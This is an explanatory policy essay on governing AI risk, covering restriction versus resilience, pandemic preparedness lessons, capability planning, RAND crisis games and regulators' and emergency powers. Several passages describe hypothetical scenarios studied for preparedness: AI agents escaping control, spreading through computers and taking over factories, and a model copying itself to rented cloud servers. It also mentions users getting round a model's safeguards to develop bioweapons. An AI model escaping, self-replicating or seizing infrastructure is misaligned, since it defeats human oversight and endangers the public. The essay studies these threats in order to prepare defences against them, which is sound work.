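How much time remains depends on how quickly others catch up. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models and models with public weights trail the leading models by about eight months, so Chinese organisations would have a model similar to Mythos Preview by the end of 2026. The leading models are also improving. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which would mean more than a threefold increase in eight months.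 Defenders with early access could therefore keep an advantage over attackers using older models, but they would need early access to every new generation and would have to fix the vulnerabilities they found each time.

The delay gave large software owners several months to make repairs and gave Anthropic time to prepare its filters. It helped volunteers much less, because they had too few people to write repairs and a more capable search tool added to their work. Nobody can say how many attacks the delay prevented.

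On 12 June the US government imposed a restriction of its own, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. According to the statement that Willison quotes, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the order at the end of June. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners.

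The order had all three features of an extraordinary measure. It was based on an expected harm, restricted a company and its customers, and used export-control powers instead of new legislation. Outsiders can't judge whether it was justified, because they don't know what the government feared. But it was poorly targeted, because an order about foreigners also cut off American hospitals and banks that were using the models to protect themselves, unless they had another way to access them.

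### Low-regret measures

A low-regret measure costs little, or pays for itself, even if the feared harm never comes. Governments can take such measures while the argument between restriction and resilience continues. The Institute for Progress looked for them after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026, asking the US government to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. The think tank was unsure how far such research would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. It proposed that any measure taken now should meet five criteria:

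1. Target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. Slow the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. Cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
4. Avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage.
5. Avoid creating a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

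The fourth criterion answers Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, which was that a careful company would fall behind careless ones. The fifth is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's fear of expanding government power. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give a shorter account of the measures that they believe pass. These are three of them:

| Recommendation | What it involves | Use if AI proves less dangerous |
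|---|---|---|
| Fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | At least $84 million a year, and 184 staff, to test models and advise officials | The government understands a technology it already uses |
| Strengthen computer security | A three-year national programme to find and repair open-source flaws with AI, and rewriting old code in a safer programming language | Fewer ordinary break-ins |
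| Strengthen biological security | $80 million a year for early detection of new pathogens, screening of synthetic DNA orders, stockpiles of masks and medicines | Better protection against natural epidemics |

Early detection of pathogens is the clearest case. Suppose it would avoid a tenth of the damage from an epidemic costing $1 trillion. By the cost-loss rule, spending $80 million a year on it would be worthwhile if such epidemics came more often than once in 1,250 years, whether they began in a laboratory, at a market or with a terrorist attack. Covid-19 cost far more than $1 trillion.

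Other recommendations among the 23 fit the label less well. The Institute for Progress also wants tighter export controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, to extend the American lead and gain more time. These controls reduce some companies' sales and could make it harder to reach the agreements with China that the think tank also recommends. A reader who doesn't share the aim of staying ahead of China may regret them a good deal. Cheap measures also compete for the same people, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a part in at least seven of the recommendations.

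Some protective measures do not need a new programme. AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, and advised organisations to install updates regularly, control access and keep thorough logs. This was good advice before AI, but many organisations had not followed it.

### Who pays for resilience

Restricting a model first burdens its developer and the customers who lose access to it, whereas resilience burdens nearly everyone else, including schools that have to replace old servers, taxpayers who fund stockpiles, and volunteers who spend evenings repairing code. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. This is also an objection to resilience, because the companies earn the income from a technology while the public pays for protection from its harms.

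Project Glasswing shifted some of the cost back to Anthropic, but most of its support didn't match the need, which was paying people to fix flaws. Of the $104 million Anthropic promised, $100 million was credit for using its own model, which makes finding flaws cheaper. Only $4 million was money that could help pay people to fix them.

When one company pays to repair an open-source program, every other user benefits, including its competitors, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Protecting shared software is therefore a natural job for governments, but they have generally done too little of it.

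Kapoor and Narayanan blame this on the way governments work. Resilience needs legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, utilities and local offices to act on advice. In the United States, many people can block or delay these steps, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. Restriction is also satisfying because it puts the burden on the company that created the danger. By May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

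The success of resilience measures is also hard to see, as it was with the Year 2000 repairs. A minister can point to a product ban but may never be able to show that paying for backup generators mattered. Climate policy has a similar imbalance. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that only 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggest that governments have a self-interested reason to spend more on resilience. A country's net gain from AI depends on how much it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption, so one that handles these well could benefit more than a rival with slightly better models. Finance ministries may find this argument more persuasive than a warning about catastrophe. It doesn't settle how to divide the cost. A government that thinks AI companies should pay more could charge them a levy, much as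 many countries make banks contribute to the fund that protects depositors.

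## What governments need to be able to do

A levy on AI companies could pay for protection, but public bodies would still have to know what to buy and be able to act on a warning. Foreseeing a danger doesn't guarantee that they can do either. Before Covid-19, the British government had ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks for more than a decade and had rehearsed for one, yet it was badly unprepared.

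### Britain's pandemic plans

An influenza pandemic was the top risk on Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials put the chance of one at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. They planned for 750,000 deaths as a "reasonable worst case", meaning a challenging but plausible one. Lord Arbuthnot later reminded the House of Lords (2023) that the director of the government's emergency planning secretariat had said other governments saw Britain's risk assessment as a "gold standard".

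In October 2016 more than 950 people from ministries, the health service, local emergency bodies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The scenario was set in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care homes and mortuary services could not expand fast enough, and organisations had planned without consulting one another.

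The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, describes how ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017. By August an official was warning that the health department had assigned too few people to it. The ministerial committee above it did not meet again after February 2017. The board went a year without meeting, from November 2018 to November 2019, and then met on 23 January 2020, the day the Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan. Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

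Officials had also planned for the wrong disease. They based their scenario for a new infection other than influenza on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, and the 2019 version assumed 200 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 225,000 people in the United Kingdom. Successive risk assessments had mentioned a national plan for SARS, but when the Inquiry asked for it, it received nothing and doubted that the plan had ever existed.

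Eight months before Cygnus, officials had rehearsed their response to an outbreak of MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. They listed twelve actions, including a briefing on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people to contain MERS in 2015. The health department made nobody responsible for the twelve actions, and nobody wrote the briefing. Meanwhile, South Korea built up a network of public and private laboratories, and in January 2020 it could quickly find and isolate people with Covid-19.

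The Inquiry found five flaws in how Britain assessed risks:

- Officials relied on a single scenario, influenza, and on how likely it was.
- They planned to cope with mass illness, and hardly considered how to stop it spreading.
- They neglected knock-on effects, including the damage that measures such as lockdowns would do.
- They overlooked people whom poor health or poverty made vulnerable.
- They did not connect the risk to the skills and equipment needed to deal with it, such as mass testing.

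The Inquiry had the benefit of hindsight. Katharine Hammond, who ran the planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that preparing for several kinds of pandemic would have taken more staff than she had. Two of its expert witnesses said that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on that scale, and the Inquiry agreed. Its criticism is strongest where officials had already recorded the weaknesses themselves. By the end of 2016 they knew that the country could not cope even with the pandemic they were expecting, and they had three years to act.

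Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, made ten recommendations, several of which are meant to keep governments from forgetting the results of emergency exercises. Governments would hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publishing the findings within three months and an action plan within six. Outsiders would regularly challenge official assumptions. An independent body, set up by law, would advise ministers on preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of society.

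### What a risk register leaves out

A risk register is a list of dangers, each scored for likelihood and impact. Officials often plot the scores on a grid and give most attention to dangers that are both likely and damaging. They could estimate the likelihood of an influenza pandemic by counting past ones, but they can't use this method for a technology that has never caused a disaster.

Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's list has a two-year horizon and a minimum chance of one in 100,000 a year. These limits make it even harder for new technologies to appear on the list. The astronomer Lord Rees objected to the two-year horizon in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). He wanted the government to plan perhaps 20 years ahead because the threat from engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks was growing every year. Until 2019, the government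 had a separate security assessment that looked 20 years ahead, but officials then merged it with the assessment of domestic emergencies.

Suppose a new technology can't cause a disaster in the next three years but has a 2% chance of doing so in each year after that. Over 20 years, the total chance is about 29%. An assessment that covers only the next two years would put the chance at zero. By the time the danger appeared on the register, protection that takes five or ten years to put in place would already be late.

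Outsiders can't easily check whether these limits still apply, because the full assessment is classified and the government has changed its method several times. According to the *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials can now update their assessment of each risk as often as they need to. This helps them notice when a danger has come closer, but it doesn't let them look further ahead.

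The grid also leaves out how well the country could cope. A witness asked a UK House of Lords committee whether a danger that is likely and damaging but very easy to mitigate is really much of a risk. The opposite case matters more for AI, where an unlikely event may deserve attention because nobody would know how to respond to it. In 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government to base its priorities mainly on impact and preparedness rather than likelihood.

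Computer Weekly's *Cyber attacks and severe space weather among extreme risks faced by UK* reports that the Lords committee found the system "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* says the committee wanted ministers to put less effort into forecasting separate dangers and more into building general resilience.

A government that ignored likelihood would have no reason to spend more on floods than on meteorites. Risk registers work reasonably well for hazards with a long record, but they cause problems when officials use them to decide what to leave out of their plans. Britain's register lists AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure on society, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency, so it gives no department an AI emergency to plan for.

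### Planning by capability

Planners can also work out what a government must be able to do by taking many different scenarios and asking who would notice each one, who would be in charge, and what powers and tools that person would have. An ability that would help in many scenarios is worth building even if each scenario is improbable. For example, the ability to cut a data centre off from the internet would help against a disobedient AI model, a thief running a stolen one, and an ordinary criminal gang.

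American defence and homeland security planners have worked this way for years. In 2026 the British government assessed 23 of its own emergency capabilities, and for the first time had a team challenge the results. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to apply the method to AI. Their example is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Officials can ask today which agency would deal with it and whether anyone could legally make the cloud company switch the machines off, even if they don't know when it might happen or how likely it is.

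The choice of scenarios can distort the resulting list of capabilities. Of the 15 disasters that the US Department of Homeland Security used to draw up its list, 12 involved terrorism, so the list favoured measures against terrorists. Mengesha and colleagues tried to limit such bias by fixing the categories of scenario beforehand. For biological threats, they asked whether the harm was intended, whether the person using the AI was authorised to do so, and whether few or many people had access to it. They then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers.

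Their pilot covers four kinds of threat: loss of control, AI-aided biological harm, AI-aided cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power in a few hands. They listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. They had time to rate only 13 of them against the scenarios.

For each pairing of capability and scenario, the raters judged whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored how much good it would do and how much harm it might cause to others. Officials can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what they care about most:

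| Decision rule | A capability counts if |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps and does no severe harm to others |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm to others |
| Do no harm | It helps and costs the government only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps and nothing else could replace it |
| Worst case | It helps, nothing else could replace it, and humanity's survival is at stake |

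Mobilising institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that holds up, a government could start with these two before deciding how cautious to be. The "decisive only" rule gave a different result, because coordination helps in nearly every crisis but seldom ends one. Mobilising institutions met that rule in only 4% of scenarios, while containing models already in use met it in 32%, more than any other capability.

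The raters thought that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. It was 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, where hospitals, health agencies and computer security teams already do related work. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that lacked one of them might fail.

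Mengesha and colleagues describe these results as tentative. The research team did the rating itself, and no more than two people rated any capability. Where no government has acted, the ratings are informed guesses. Because every scenario has equal weight, the choice of scenarios determines the results. The method also shows only what governments need, not what any particular government has or when it should build the rest. A complete version would need several raters, each making 1,820 assessments.

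The result for biological threats needs particular care because the raters assumed a generally competent government. Many people would have described Britain that way in 2019, when it had a public health agency, a pandemic plan and a national health service, but the plan largely failed when Covid-19 arrived. Existing institutions may well be better suited to handling an epidemic than a runaway AI system, but that does not show they would handle an epidemic well.

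Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive first steps: naming a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and checking which contacts officials already have with AI companies and foreign regulators. Nobody in Britain yet has the job of working out what all departments together would need. Naming a lead institution is in tension with the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendation to stop putting one department in charge of emergencies that affect the whole of society. A government could reconcile the two by naming one office to respond first and a cabinet committee to take over if the crisis spreads.

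### What players lacked in crisis games

RAND has used two-hour simulations, its "Day After" games, to try to find out what officials would want in an AI emergency. The games usually have 10 to 16 players, mostly acting as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. The players receive a briefing on a crisis, discuss what to do, and then learn how the crisis has developed.

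*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these games. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players who suspected China of the attack wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI system wanted China's help in locking down networks before the system spread. The United States could hardly do both, so the players first needed a reliable way to attribute the attack.

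A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own were spreading through the world's computers and taking over factories. The players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but did not know which ones they were or whether the government could shut them down. They asked for backup systems, a list of vulnerable infrastructure, communications that the agents could not have compromised, and a private line to Beijing set up in advance. They also found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres.

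RAND has since published results from other scenarios. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 119 people played ten games about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven more, in which China exploits American anger over AI and then attacks AI infrastructure:

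| Scenario | Games | What players most wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI agents | 4 | Attribution, targeted shutdowns, a response plan |
| AI-designed virus | 10 | Early detection of new diseases |
| Foreign campaign against AI | 7 | Faster attribution, clear roles for federal and state officials |

RAND reports that 26 more games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, used five other scenarios, including a surprise cyberattack and a dispute over energy in Korea.

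Games like these show what people look for under pressure, but not whether it would have worked. Players who learn that AI agents have taken over factories will ask for a way to stop them. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places in the four rogue-agent games, and current or former government officials filled the other 17. RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of the missing tools supplied, which would be a better test. The need for attribution is the most convincing result so far, because it came up in two quite different scenarios.

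*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, reached similar conclusions by examining how the US government would detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users get round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, a new model speeds up an AI company's research tenfold. Some employees believe it is becoming dangerous, but they don't know which official to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously.

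Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular government interviews with AI companies' employees, and inspectors based at the companies, like those at American nuclear power stations. They also recommended an emergency unit, written plans and regular drills, and pointed out that the US government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks.

Parts of this now exist. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. But Anthropic chooses to let the evaluators in and decides what they see, whereas nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter.

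### Who can inspect, restrict or stop an AI system

Governments differ widely in their powers over the most capable general-purpose models:

| | Inspect | Restrict or stop | Main body |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission can demand documents and test models | It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it | European AI Office |
| United States, federal | Officials test models by agreement with companies | No law written for the purpose; the president has used export controls | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
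| California | Developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents | The state can seek fines but can't order a model off the market | Office of Emergency Services |
| United Kingdom | Officials test models by agreement with companies | No law written for the purpose; regulators can act within their own fields | AI Security Institute |

The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. If it can't settle a question from documents, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert it to a danger.

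These powers have gaps. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could intervene if a model escaped from a company's test environment. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The procedures are also better suited to a dispute lasting months than an emergency lasting hours, since the Commission may begin by holding a formal dialogue with the company.

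The US government showed it can act quickly when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models in June 2026. But rules that depend on a president can also end quickly. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share the results of their safety tests with the government, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a respected testing body, but it can't compel anyone to do anything. If it finds a dangerous ability in an AI model, it can tell ministers and the company, but the company decides what to do about it. Other regulators have powers over parts of the problem. The Information Commissioner, for example, can order a firm to stop using personal data. But none of them has the job of stopping a model because it helps people make weapons.

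The three specialist bodies are small for the work they have to do. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from leading AI companies. When the Commission created the AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff across five units, only one of which dealt with safety. Congress gave the American centre's predecessor $10 million in 2024. The Institute for Progress now wants the centre to have about eight times that amount each year.

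None of the three bodies is independent in the way that many central banks are. Each belongs to a ministry or, in Europe, to the Commission, all of which also promote the AI industry. Ministers can change the bodies' priorities at will. In 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the American government removed "Safety" from the name of its own.

The British and American bodies also depend on the companies they test. If a company dislikes what an institute publishes, it can offer less access to its next model. A legal right to test models would remove that pressure. It would also let an institute examine a developer that refused to cooperate, which is probably the one officials most need to know about.

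### Emergency powers

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, warns that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal before there is an emergency. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Many American states let a governor declare an emergency over any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The governor may then be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Legislators wrote these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind.

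Covid-19 showed how hard it is to limit emergency powers during a crisis. Michigan's governor could extend an emergency indefinitely under a 1945 law, until the state's supreme court struck it down. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. By then governors had already used their powers, and the argument over them had become partisan.

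The Cato Institute accepts that an AI emergency could happen and that a governor might have to respond to it. It wants legislators to agree on limits beforehand:

- **Trigger.** A declaration should depend on findings that others can verify, for example by a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own warning would not be enough.
- **Approval.** A declaration should lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it.
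- **Duration.** It should expire on a fixed date, and each renewal should need a new vote and new evidence.
- **Tools.** The law should list the powers available for AI incidents, and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking over property.

The limits on approval and duration would barely hinder the response to a real crisis, because a governor could still act in the first hours. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 has similar limits. Emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve them, and they last for 30 days at most before ministers have to make them again. Within those strict time limits, the Act gives ministers very broad powers, including the power to confiscate or destroy property. No government has used these emergency powers, even during Covid-19, when ministers relied on other laws.

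The other two limits are harder to apply to AI. The company that built a system may be the only organisation that knows it has escaped, and a governor who had to wait for independent confirmation could lose the most important hours. Officials could act on the company's warning for two or three days while specialists checked it. Excluding control over property is also difficult, because the machines that RAND's players wanted to switch off belonged to private companies.

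A legislature could deal with both by writing a narrow power in advance. The law might let one named official order a particular data centre to disconnect for 72 hours, allow an extension only if an independent technical body confirmed the danger, and compensate the owner if the alarm proved false. This power would be much harder to abuse than a general emergency declaration, and engineers could practise carrying out the order. The technical body would need enough staff to examine an unfamiliar AI system within three days, and no government could assemble it after the order had gone out.
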